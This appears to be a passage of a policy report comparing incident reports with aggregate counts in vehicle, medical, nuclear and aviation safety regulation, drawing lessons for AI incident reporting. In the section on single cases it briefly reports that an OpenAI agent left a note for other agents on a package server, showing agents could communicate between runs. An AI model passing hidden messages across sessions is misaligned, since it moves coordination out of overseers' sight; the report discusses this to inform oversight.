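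Loss of power steering is easy to count because drivers notice it and describe it in similar terms, and there is an obvious code for it. NHTSA could count those reports without first knowing how two systems interacted. The ignition switch defect was harder to count because it had none of these advantages.

In its response to the audit, NHTSA reported 1,060 defect investigations over the previous decade, leading to 1,889 recalls. But it did not break these down by the kind of data that prompted them, so we can't tell from the totals how many investigations began because of the counts. Counts probably contributed to more cases than the ignition switch story suggests, usually alongside complaints or field reports.

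### The plan to replace most counts

In 2021 Congress asked NHTSA to evaluate its early warning data. The agency reported in May 2023 that the most effective data were copies of field reports, claims of death and injury, property damage claims, foreign recalls, and manufacturers' notices to dealers and owners. Counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective and took a lot of work. But manufacturers report property damage claims only as counts, so NHTSA did find some counts effective. The agency did not say how many investigations each kind of data had led to, so its ranking is based on its experience and its talks with industry.

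From those talks, NHTSA concluded that incident-level reports are the most likely to reveal a defect early. It proposed 24 changes, including these:

- Manufacturers would submit individual records of dealer field reports and property damage claims, and would send counts only for warranty claims.
- Field reports and claims would arrive monthly instead of quarterly, because the quarterly schedule can delay them by up to 90 days.
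- Each record would include the vehicle identification number, and production figures would use matching descriptions, so that analysts could calculate failure rates for a particular engine or factory.
- NHTSA would revise component codes that were too broad. It named "Electrical" and "Engine and Engine Cooling", two of the headings under which GM had filed reports on the ignition switch.

The agency could still add up the individual records. It could also search their text for "knee" and "key" across every component code, then compare the results by model.

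NHTSA also proposes excluding warranty claims from repair campaigns, in which a manufacturer invites owners to bring in their cars for a free repair. Each repair becomes a warranty claim, so a successful campaign can look like a sudden rise in failures. NHTSA says such campaigns frequently set off its statistical alarm.

Its boldest proposal was that manufacturers give NHTSA a "safety evaluations list" every two months, naming the possible safety problems they were investigating internally. Even with the other changes, the agency expected its analysis of incidents without a claim of death, injury or damage to cover less than 10% of the data available to manufacturers. The list would show officials what the companies had found in the rest.

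In February 2024, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that NHTSA had not estimated the extra work, which is the general argument against most detailed reporting (Auto Innovators, 2024). The group also said that dropping the complaint counts would save most companies little because they had automated them years ago. It added that frequent deadlines could slow manufacturers' own analysis, and that NHTSA wanted continual updates to information that companies had previously reported once.

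The safety evaluations list drew the strongest criticism. Auto Innovators pointed out that in 2001 NHTSA had considered asking for internal investigations but decided against it after manufacturers argued that nobody could say exactly when an investigation begins. A minor quality problem may turn out to be dangerous, and an engineer may dismiss an alarming report at once. The group thought the proposed list of 21 data items would require companies to investigate before anyone had identified a defect.

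This is a fair objection to an undefined duty, but a less persuasive one to having any such list. NHTSA had already agreed on lists with Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks in 2020, as part of settlements over alleged violations. Auto Innovators replies that those agreements depended on each company's internal process. A duty on all manufacturers would need a clearer trigger, such as the date a company assigns an engineer to a possible safety fault.

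The group also noticed that NHTSA wrote almost nothing in its report about how it analysed the data it already had, as if more data would by itself lead to better results. The ignition switch case makes this criticism hard to dismiss, because NHTSA had received some 15,600 field reports on the cars GM recalled, and its main difficulty was recognising the few that mattered.

The 2023 report did not change manufacturers' duties. NHTSA said it expected to propose the changes as a new rule, but it had not yet done so when the trade group commented nine months later.

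### Crash reports for automated cars

For automated driving, NHTSA chose individual reports from the start. Its 2021 Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake at the same time but requires a person to remain attentive. Companies must report certain crashes on public roads if either system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

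The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the order extended the reporting deadline from one day to five. The five-day deadline applies if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it also applies if a vehicle needs towing.

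Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a company must still report a crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something, so the exemption mainly covers minor bumps in which another vehicle hits the automated one. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the amendment also ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash, which had inflated simple counts of crashes.

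Companies must update a five-day report the following month if they learn something materially new about, for example, the damage, the car's movement before the crash or whether the system was in use. The order makes most of a report public, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Outsiders may therefore learn that a crash happened and how severe it was, but little about why the software failed.

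The order has survived a change of administration. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's account, mentions speculation in 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, but finds that the amendment kept its basic structure and eased some duties. Mondaq's *NHTSA To Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make the order permanent and says it expires in April 2026. That date probably applies to the April 2023 version, since the amended order runs for three years from April 2025.

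The order lacks a denominator, such as the miles each fleet drives. A Senate bill would require monthly mileage split by make, model and model year, among other things, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to improve incident reporting with respect to certain autonomous vehicles*.

### California's disengagement counts

California had mileage data, but the event it counted was hard to interpret. From 2014 it required companies testing automated cars to report every year how often the cars "disengaged", meaning that a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

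Ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement can penalize cautious testing. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each one's software fails ten times. The first company's drivers take over only when the software fails, so it gets 10,000 miles per disengagement. The second company's drivers also take over 90 times as a precaution, for example near schools, so it gets only 1,000. The second company looks ten times worse, although its software is just as reliable.

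A company could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening or by sending its cars to quieter roads. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the state dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine interventions. If a regulator counted how often companies' staff stopped an AI agent during testing, the count could have the same problem, because it would fall if supervisors became less careful.

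California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they expand collision reporting and require data on system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking and miles travelled. The exact requirements depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

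During testing, a takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or deterioration that prevented the software from driving reliably. In the example above, both companies would report ten system failures. Industry had asked for this measure, partly to avoid reporting harmless interventions. It is more relevant to safety, but a company must decide why its driver took over, and it could classify a doubtful case as a precaution. The new rules let the state check by requiring a company to supply specific information about an incident on a public road.

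## What do summary and individual reports show in medicine?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had opposite problems with reports on medical devices and drugs. It let some device makers replace individual reports with spreadsheets that doctors couldn't see. It received so many individual reports from drug trials that its reviewers could learn little from most of them.

### Spreadsheets instead of reports

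A device maker normally has 30 days to report that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

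In 1997 the FDA began exempting some manufacturers from part of this duty under a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting. KFF Health News' 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, traces the idea to Larry Kessler, then an FDA official. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that Kessler found the work "mind-numbing". He proposed that manufacturers send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could look for new problems and sudden increases in old ones.

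Each row in the spreadsheets covered one event and gave its date, the manufacturer, the brand and model, the type of harm and one or more codes for what had gone wrong. The spreadsheets left out the written accounts. In the terms used for AI incidents, they fell between a count by category and an incident-level report. An FDA analyst could add up the rows for one model, but couldn't read how a particular device had failed or what the surgeon was doing at the time.

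The FDA limited the exemptions to risks it considered well known. Jeff Shuren, who directed the agency's device centre, defended this choice even as he closed the programme, explaining in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019) that summaries had left staff more time for new and poorly understood risks. That was a sensible way to use 15 people, but an event can be well known even when its cause is not understood. For example, "misfired" describes what a surgeon saw, and many different faults could have caused it.

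### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and closes the edges with rows of staples. If the stapler cuts a large blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death. Staplers malfunctioned so often that Kessler considered them an easy choice for the new programme.

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He searched the public MAUDE database for similar cases and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a database that only the FDA could read, so less than 1% of the reports were public.

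The public record was less empty than the figures for that year suggest. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* counts about 56,000 hidden malfunction reports out of nearly 110,000 in all from 2011 to 2018, so about half were public. The share is higher largely because these totals also include reports filed under "staples", which experts considered another name for the same problem. Someone who searched MAUDE only for staplers would have missed most of the public reports as well as the hidden ones, much as carmakers' codes scattered the evidence on GM's ignition switch.

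The exemptions also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, which owned the market leader, filed summary reports for staplers until July 2017. The other large manufacturer, Ethicon, said it had never used an exemption. A hospital that compared their public records would therefore have favoured Medtronic, which had permission to report elsewhere. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and ignore the rest.

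When the exemption ended, the public count jumped. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. An analyst who didn't know about the reporting change could have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

The FDA could see the spreadsheets, so secrecy doesn't explain why it acted slowly. In a 2004 article, FDA official Lori Brown used the hidden data to count more than 5,100 reports from the programme's first 28 months. She also called 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern". Yet staplers stayed in the lowest-risk class, alongside tongue depressors, and manufacturers could sell new models without submitting them to the FDA first.

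That changed after journalists began to ask about the programme. In March 2019 the FDA warned doctors about staplers in a letter, *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples*, and acknowledged that manufacturers had sent "many more" malfunction reports as summaries. The next month it proposed moving staplers to a higher-risk class. *Statement from Jeffrey Shuren, M.D., J.D., Director of the FDA’s Center* based the proposal on more than 41,000 individual reports from January 2011 to March 2018, including 366 deaths. The reports described staple lines that opened, devices that wouldn't fire and surgeons who used staples of the wrong size. The first two problems call for mechanical tests and the third for clearer labels, and the FDA proposed both. It completed the reclassification in October 2021.

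Full reports on the hidden malfunctions might have led to these measures sooner, but there is little reason to be confident of that, because the FDA already had thousands of public reports with written accounts, including reports of the deaths, and took years to act. Publishing the full reports would at least have let surgeons like Kwazneski judge the risk for themselves.

### What the FDA released in 2019

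In June 2019 the FDA formally ended Alternative Summary Reporting. It had granted 108 exemptions under the programme. It revoked the last ones, which 13 manufacturers held for dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, and published the data it had received since 1999.

KFF Health News puts the release at 5.7 million reports, while the FDA describes its files as containing more than six million records. Neither figure is an exact count of events. When a manufacturer sent more information about an event, that information was added as a second record, so counting every row counts some events twice. From 2017, manufacturers also had to file a public "companion" report with each quarter's total, and adding those totals to the spreadsheets counts the same events again.

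The FDA had created other exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 alleged injuries. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot reported about 1,400 alleged injuries in the same way. It received permission to do so within months after Marty Makary, a Johns Hopkins professor who later became FDA commissioner, criticized the company for publicly reporting so few injuries.

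Heart valve makers could even combine deaths, up to 297 in one filing, if the reports came from a registry that tracked every patient. The manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, replied that this avoided duplicate reports from different sources. That is an advantage of a registry, which can also supply the number of patients who received the valve. But an outsider counting filings in MAUDE would have counted hundreds of deaths as a single report.

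### The malfunction summaries in use now

The FDA did not give up summaries. Its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting programme started in August 2018 and covers more than 5,600 types of device. The aim was to reduce the number of individual reports while keeping enough detail for the agency to monitor devices, according to Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*. Its conditions correct several weaknesses of the older programme:

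| Condition | Alternative Summary Reporting, 1997–2019 | Malfunction summaries, since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Manufacturers with an exemption | Any maker of an eligible device type |
| Deaths | Excluded, except for certain heart valves | Excluded |
| Serious injuries | Included for some devices | Excluded |
| Frequency | Every quarter, half-year or year | Every quarter |
| What the public sees | Nothing until 2017, then quarterly totals | Every summary, in MAUDE |

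The FDA can also demand individual reports on an eligible device if it needs them to address a public health problem. Under the notice that set up the programme, a manufacturer must report a new type of malfunction individually when it first occurs. Manufacturers can therefore use summaries only for types of malfunction that the FDA has already had a chance to read about.

This rule depends on how the manufacturer classifies the event. A company that codes a software fault as "failure to fire" can add it to a familiar group, and nobody at the FDA will know the cause is new. The limit on serious injuries is easier to check, because a hospital or patient may complain separately.

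### Late and incomplete reports

Some summaries still cover more than malfunctions. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that the FDA continued to allow summaries of adverse events after 2019 under exemptions it never published. He describes a study in *The BMJ* in which Alyssa Zhou and colleagues examined all the adverse event summaries that manufacturers filed in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025.

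The 6,308 summaries covered 159,503 events. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), the annual number of summaries more than doubled, from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024, and 91% of the events involved devices in the highest-risk class. Manufacturers coded the device's problem as "insufficient information" in 38% of the summaries. Another code, for cases where nobody identified a problem with the device or its use, appeared in 57%. That code can be accurate, since a device can harm a patient while working as designed, but analysts can't use it to group events by problem.

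In 423 summaries, the manufacturer mistakenly entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the totals. Those summaries must have averaged about 29 events each. Someone reading a long report can usually tell that it describes more than one patient, but a computer that adds up the number field will repeat the error.

More than half of the summaries (55%) missed the 30-day deadline. Quarterly reporting may be partly responsible, because an event from the first week of a quarter is almost three months old when the quarter ends. But some individual reports are late too. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined manufacturers' reports in MAUDE. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), 71.0% arrived on time, 13.6% were late, and 15.5%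 had missing or invalid dates. About two thirds of the late reports came more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event.

Three manufacturers filed over half of the late reports. BD, which filed many late reports, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that they came from a search of 2 million old service records after a 2020 inspection, and that it had not held back customers' complaints. If so, some late reports came from a company finding events it had previously missed, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs. A regulator that punished every late report equally would discourage such searches.

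### Expedited reports from drug trials

In drug trials, the FDA had the opposite problem of too many individual reports. The sponsor of a trial, usually the company developing the drug, must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. It must also inform the doctors running the trial. Cancer centres receive so many of these reports that Perez, Finnigan and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting*, studied how trial sites could receive and manage them online.

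People in cancer trials are often very ill, so they have infections, blood clots and heart attacks whether or not they take the new drug. A report that one patient had a heart attack after the third dose may be complete and accurate, yet a reviewer can't tell from it whether the drug was responsible.

In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reviewed a random sample of 160 safety reports to the agency's cancer office and judged only 22 of them (14%) informative. Given the small sample, the true share was probably between 9% and 20%. The other reports took time to write, send, read and file, and they made the useful ones harder to find. Sponsors probably sent them because the FDA can penalise a company for a missing report but not for an unnecessary one. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025),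 Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose an adverse event system for AI and warn that overly broad reporting duties could likewise produce too many poor reports.

The FDA had tried to prevent this with a rule it issued in 2010. A sponsor should send an expedited report only if there is evidence that the drug caused the event, and the rule recognises three kinds of evidence:

- a single case of an event that is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels;
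- one or more cases of an event that is not usually associated with drugs but is rare in the people taking this one, such as a torn tendon;
- an analysis of all cases showing that an event is more common among patients on the drug than in a comparison group.

The last kind applies to events such as heart attacks in older patients. Suppose 500 patients take a new drug and 500 take the standard treatment. Sixty patients on the new drug have a heart attack, and 40 on the standard treatment do. If the drug caused the difference, about 40 of the 60 would have had a heart attack anyway, and even very detailed reports on individual patients are unlikely to show which ones. Comparing the two groups is much more informative, because a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance in only about one in 30 such trials. The sponsor can send that analysis as one report instead of 60.

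Comparing the groups takes extra work, because in many trials neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the new drug. Somebody independent of the trial team has to break that secrecy and make the comparison. The analysis also has to be competent. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials in four leading medical journals, found that researchers often ignored repeated events in the same patient or ran many statistical tests on too few patients.

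### Three ways to watch a drug on sale

Trials also miss rare reactions because they include too few people. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 500 patients on the drug has only about a 5% chance of including even one case. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure from it. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after it approves a drug, and it combines several kinds of reports.

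Individual case reports of drug reactions come from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Manufacturers must pass on reports of serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. A good report includes the dose, the timing, the patient's other illnesses and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. If the symptoms returned when the patient took it again, even one case can be strong evidence that the drug caused them. These reports are most useful for reactions that doctors rarely see in patients who aren't taking the drug.

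Manufacturers also send periodic reports, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year. Each report combines the period's cases with the company's assessment of them. The international format that the FDA accepts also requires an estimate of how many patients took the drug, so the assessor can compare the number of cases with the number of patients. Their weakness is that the company selects and interprets much of the evidence about its own product.

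Statistical screening, such as with the proportional reporting ratio, looks for drug-reaction combinations that no single doctor or company would notice. If 40 doctors in different cities each report one patient with the same unusual rash, none of them may suspect a pattern, but a computer can find it. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a 2007 law directed the agency to screen its drug reports every two weeks and publish a list of potential signals every quarter. Listing a drug means only that the FDA is investigating. Its staff then go back to the individual reports and other data, and may change the label or require more research.

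Each method can make up for a weakness in another. Screening can direct staff to 40 reports they would never have read together, and the accounts can show that 35 of those patients were also taking an older drug known to cause the rash. The periodic reports help staff account for changes in use, although a new drug is still hard to assess because reports rise around its launch. *Pituitary-Related Adverse Events and Onset Patterns Caused by Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of Japanese reports on cancer drugs, calls this the "Weber effect". Reports to a regulator could rise in a similar way after the release of an AI model, when many users are trying it for the first time.

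Reports of any kind still depend on someone noticing an event and sending the form. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) says that an editorial published with the study by Everhart and colleagues argued for active surveillance, which uses records from routine medical care. With those records, researchers can count patients who used a device without trouble as well as those who were harmed.

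### When one case is enough

The main difference between Stevens-Johnson syndrome and a heart attack is how often each would happen without the drug. If a severe skin reaction affects three people per million each year, there is only about one chance in 330 that even one case would occur among 1,000 people taking a harmless drug in a year-long trial. A detailed report of one case therefore deserves immediate attention, because more patients would be hurt before a statistical trend appeared.

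Rarity alone can mislead, though. If doctors in the same trial watched for 100 different reactions, each as rare as this one, they would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one even if the drug were harmless. Under the FDA's rule, a single case is therefore sufficient only if the event is also strongly associated with drugs. A plausible mechanism makes a single case more convincing, but identifying one requires a fairly detailed report.

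In May 2026, OpenAI's agent left a note for other agents on a package server. This case resembles the skin reaction, since it was enough on its own to show that agents could communicate between runs. But if existing models ignored an instruction in two of every 1,000 tasks and a new model did so in three, a transcript of one failure would look much the same from either. Over 100,000 tasks each, an existing model would fail about 200 times and the new one about 300 times, a difference of about 4.5 standard deviations. To detect that difference, a regulator would need both totals and the number of tasks.

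A developer that has kept the model and the test environment can also run the same situation hundreds of times with one part changed. Doctors can't do this, because a patient who has had a heart attack can't go back and take the standard treatment instead. AISI's simulations after the Mythos 5 case came close to this kind of rerun. With a detailed enough record of one event, a developer can measure how often the behaviour recurs without waiting for it to happen again outside the laboratory.

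## What do nuclear, aviation and offshore reports show about precursors?

Disasters at nuclear reactors, on airliners and at offshore wells are so rare that regulators have to learn mostly from minor precursors. All three industries collect detailed reports on such events. These reports can reveal hazards before a disaster, but in the past even clear warnings have sometimes gone unused.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

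On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. With less heat leaving, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times to reduce the pressure, then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded the sequence in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*.

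The operators shut the reactor down by hand. Within six minutes the pressure had fallen so far that the remaining water was at boiling point. Steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how much water the system held, so the gauge rose to its maximum while the reactor was losing water. According to the President's Commission that investigated the later accident at Three Mile Island, the operators apparently relied on the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged.

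On 28 March 1979, the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor, like the one at Davis-Besse, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically. At Three Mile Island, too, the pressuriser level rose and operators cut back the emergency water. But this reactor had been close to full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

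Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 event. The President's Commission found that both had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox proposed new instructions, but colleagues in another department had questions about them, and the company had sent its customers no new instructions by the time of the accident.

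The investigators at Davis-Besse already knew that the valve had stuck, that the gauge reading was misleading and that the operators had made matters worse, so more detail about the valve would not have helped. A repair could fix that one valve, but operators at every similar plant could misread the gauge in the same way, and only a message to those plants could have corrected that.

### From an event report to a probability

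By law, American reactor operators must send the NRC a licensee event report after any of a list of specified events, usually within 60 days of discovering it. That deadline leaves time for an investigation. The report covers the sequence of events, the cause, the corrective action and any similar earlier events at the plant. For each failed component, it gives the manufacturer and model and, if the operator knows, how and why it failed.

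NRC analysts then estimate how close each event came to a disaster. Their Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A review group had recommended such work the year before. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events back to 1969.

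The analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event would have led to severe reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They do this by matching the failures in the event to accident sequences in a model of the plant (NRC 1999). The model includes the further failures that would have been needed to cause that damage.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. In a simplified model, core damage then requires all of the following:

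- two emergency diesel generators both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 50;
- a steam-driven pump fails, with a probability of 1 in 20;
- staff don't restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 5.

If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 4 in a million. The programme's basic threshold for a precursor is one in a million, so this event would usually qualify. If one generator had already been broken when the power failed, its probability of failure would be 1 instead of 1 in 50, which raises the result to 200 in a million. Either event would add one to a count of power losses, but the second was 50 times more likely to lead to core damage.

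The probabilities come from operators' records of how often they try to use each type of component and how often it fails. If a type of generator failed to start in 3 of 150 attempts, its estimated probability of failure would be 1 in 50. Plants can pool these figures because many use similar generators, pumps and valves. Real models also include shared causes of failure, such as contaminated fuel that would stop both generators.

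Analysts can use the same model for a fault that hasn't yet caused an event. Suppose inspectors find that one generator had been unable to run for 94 days at a plant that loses outside power three times a century on average. The chance of losing power during those 94 days was about 0.8%. Multiplying this by the extra risk from the broken generator (196 in a million) gives an increase of about 1.5 in a million, which makes the fault a precursor. If staff had found it after 30 days, the increase would have been about 0.5 in a million, below the threshold.

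The calculation therefore depends on when the fault began as well as what failed. Dates also let analysts find overlapping faults at the same plant. At Watts Bar in Tennessee in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve, which disabled one of two cooling trains while the other was out for maintenance. A report of either outage alone would have looked routine. The operator reopened the valve after four minutes, and the NRC rated the safety significance as very low.

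### Ten precursors from 165 reports

American nuclear operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts ruled out 141 in an initial screening and studied the other 24, nine of which proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a diesel generator had failed a test and the operator had filed no event report. The year before, operators filed 138 reports and analysts studied 19 of them more closely, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024). Because each report is detailed, the agency can reserve its most demanding analysis for a small share of them.

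Analysts found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk from these two was nearly 70 times the average from the other 72. A regulator that tracked only the number of precursors would barely notice whether a year included one of these two.

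Hunter also found 16 precursors involving diesel generator failures in the past three years, which ties the record for any three-year period. The ten-year trend was not statistically significant, but an official can still check whether the failures have anything in common, because the reports name the generators and describe their faults.

Even a count based on risk depends on the threshold. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a conditional probability of 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, while a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July did count, even though its probability was lower, at 4 in a million. The threshold for events that disrupt a running reactor is one in a million, or higher at plants where an ordinary loss of cooling water supply would be riskier than that. At Waterford it was 18 in a million. The NRC publishes its precursors in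 a searchable database, so outsiders can examine individual precursors as well as the total.

### Green indicators and a corroded reactor

The NRC also uses performance indicators, which are counts adjusted for exposure. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor is critical when it sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year. A plant with two unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 critical hours scores 2 × 7,000 / 8,000, or 1.75. A score above 3 changes the indicator from green to white and leads to more inspection.

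Counting shutdowns is sensible because they are easy to define and hard to hide, and adjusting for operating time prevents a plant from looking safe just because it was idle. Frequent shutdowns also test safety equipment more often. But the indicator can only detect problems that cause shutdowns.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the steel head that covers the reactor vessel. Over several years, boric acid from a slow leak of cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

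The plant's performance indicators had been green. The corrosion had not caused shutdowns, and the leak was well below the limit for the cooling system as a whole. No indicator measured the thickness of the reactor head. The NRC later estimated the increase in core damage probability at about 6 in 1,000, far above the risk of most precursors, but it could do so only after workers had found the cavity.

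Workers had also seen boric acid deposits on the head during earlier refuelling stops. From 1999, rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of instruments that monitored the air around the reactor so often that staff had to replace the filters every few days. Boric acid also fouled the air coolers. Staff applied a separate routine remedy to each problem and did not trace them to one cause. A component-level report on the filters that included the colour of the particles would have given an engineer a reason to ask what was rusting, whereas a higher total of clogged filters would more likely have led someone to order more filters.

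### Three kinds of aviation report

The United States collects several kinds of report on minor aviation events. Air traffic staff file a mandatory occurrence report when, for example, aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and regulates airlines, can see from these reports where the system has come under strain.

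Airlines must also send the FAA a service difficulty report when certain parts fail or malfunction. The report identifies the aircraft and the part, and describes the failure and its apparent cause, such as wear or a crack. Many airlines fly the same models, so an engineer can compare a cracked part at one airline with the same part at another. Like a licensee event report, a service difficulty report describes equipment problems well but gives less detail about the decisions of crews and controllers.

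NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of those decisions. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

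NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe in their own words what happened, why they think it happened and what they did about it. Analysts with aviation experience read the accounts and may phone the writer with questions. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can deal with it. NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules, and people who report promptly receive some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to be frank.

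A pilot can explain that two runway signs look alike at night, or that a controller's instruction was ambiguous, even if no one has created a category for that problem. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may only mean that more people have decided to submit them.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated. Its chair's testimony to Congress, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, includes the investigators' figures on earlier close encounters:

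| Source | What it recorded | Average | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls with helicopters near the airport | 18 a year | Airlines and the FAA each reviewed some |
| Automatic collision warnings in cockpits | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | 15 a month | Data from ground receivers not widely available |
| The FAA's automated risk system | Aircraft within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month | FAA staff reviewed the reports it generated |
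| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 5.6 a month | FAA did not use the data for this purpose |

Depending on the source, the airport had about 18, 67, 180 or 4,680 close encounters a year. These figures are compatible because each counts something different. But there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates after the accident conflicted with later ones. The Board formed a group to determine what data existed and who had used it.

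The risk of a collision between airliners and helicopters was known. An early NTSB analysis, reported by the public radio station KBIA (2025), found 15,214 close encounters between them in 944,179 airline operations from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

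A breakdown by place was even more useful. When investigators mapped the radar data, one cluster was around the collision site. A helicopter correctly following its route at 200 feet along the river's eastern shore could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33. Price adds that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded their altitude limit at least once. Because 75 feet left almost no room for error, these figures alone would have justified a review of the route, even if investigators did not know why any one pilot had flown too high.

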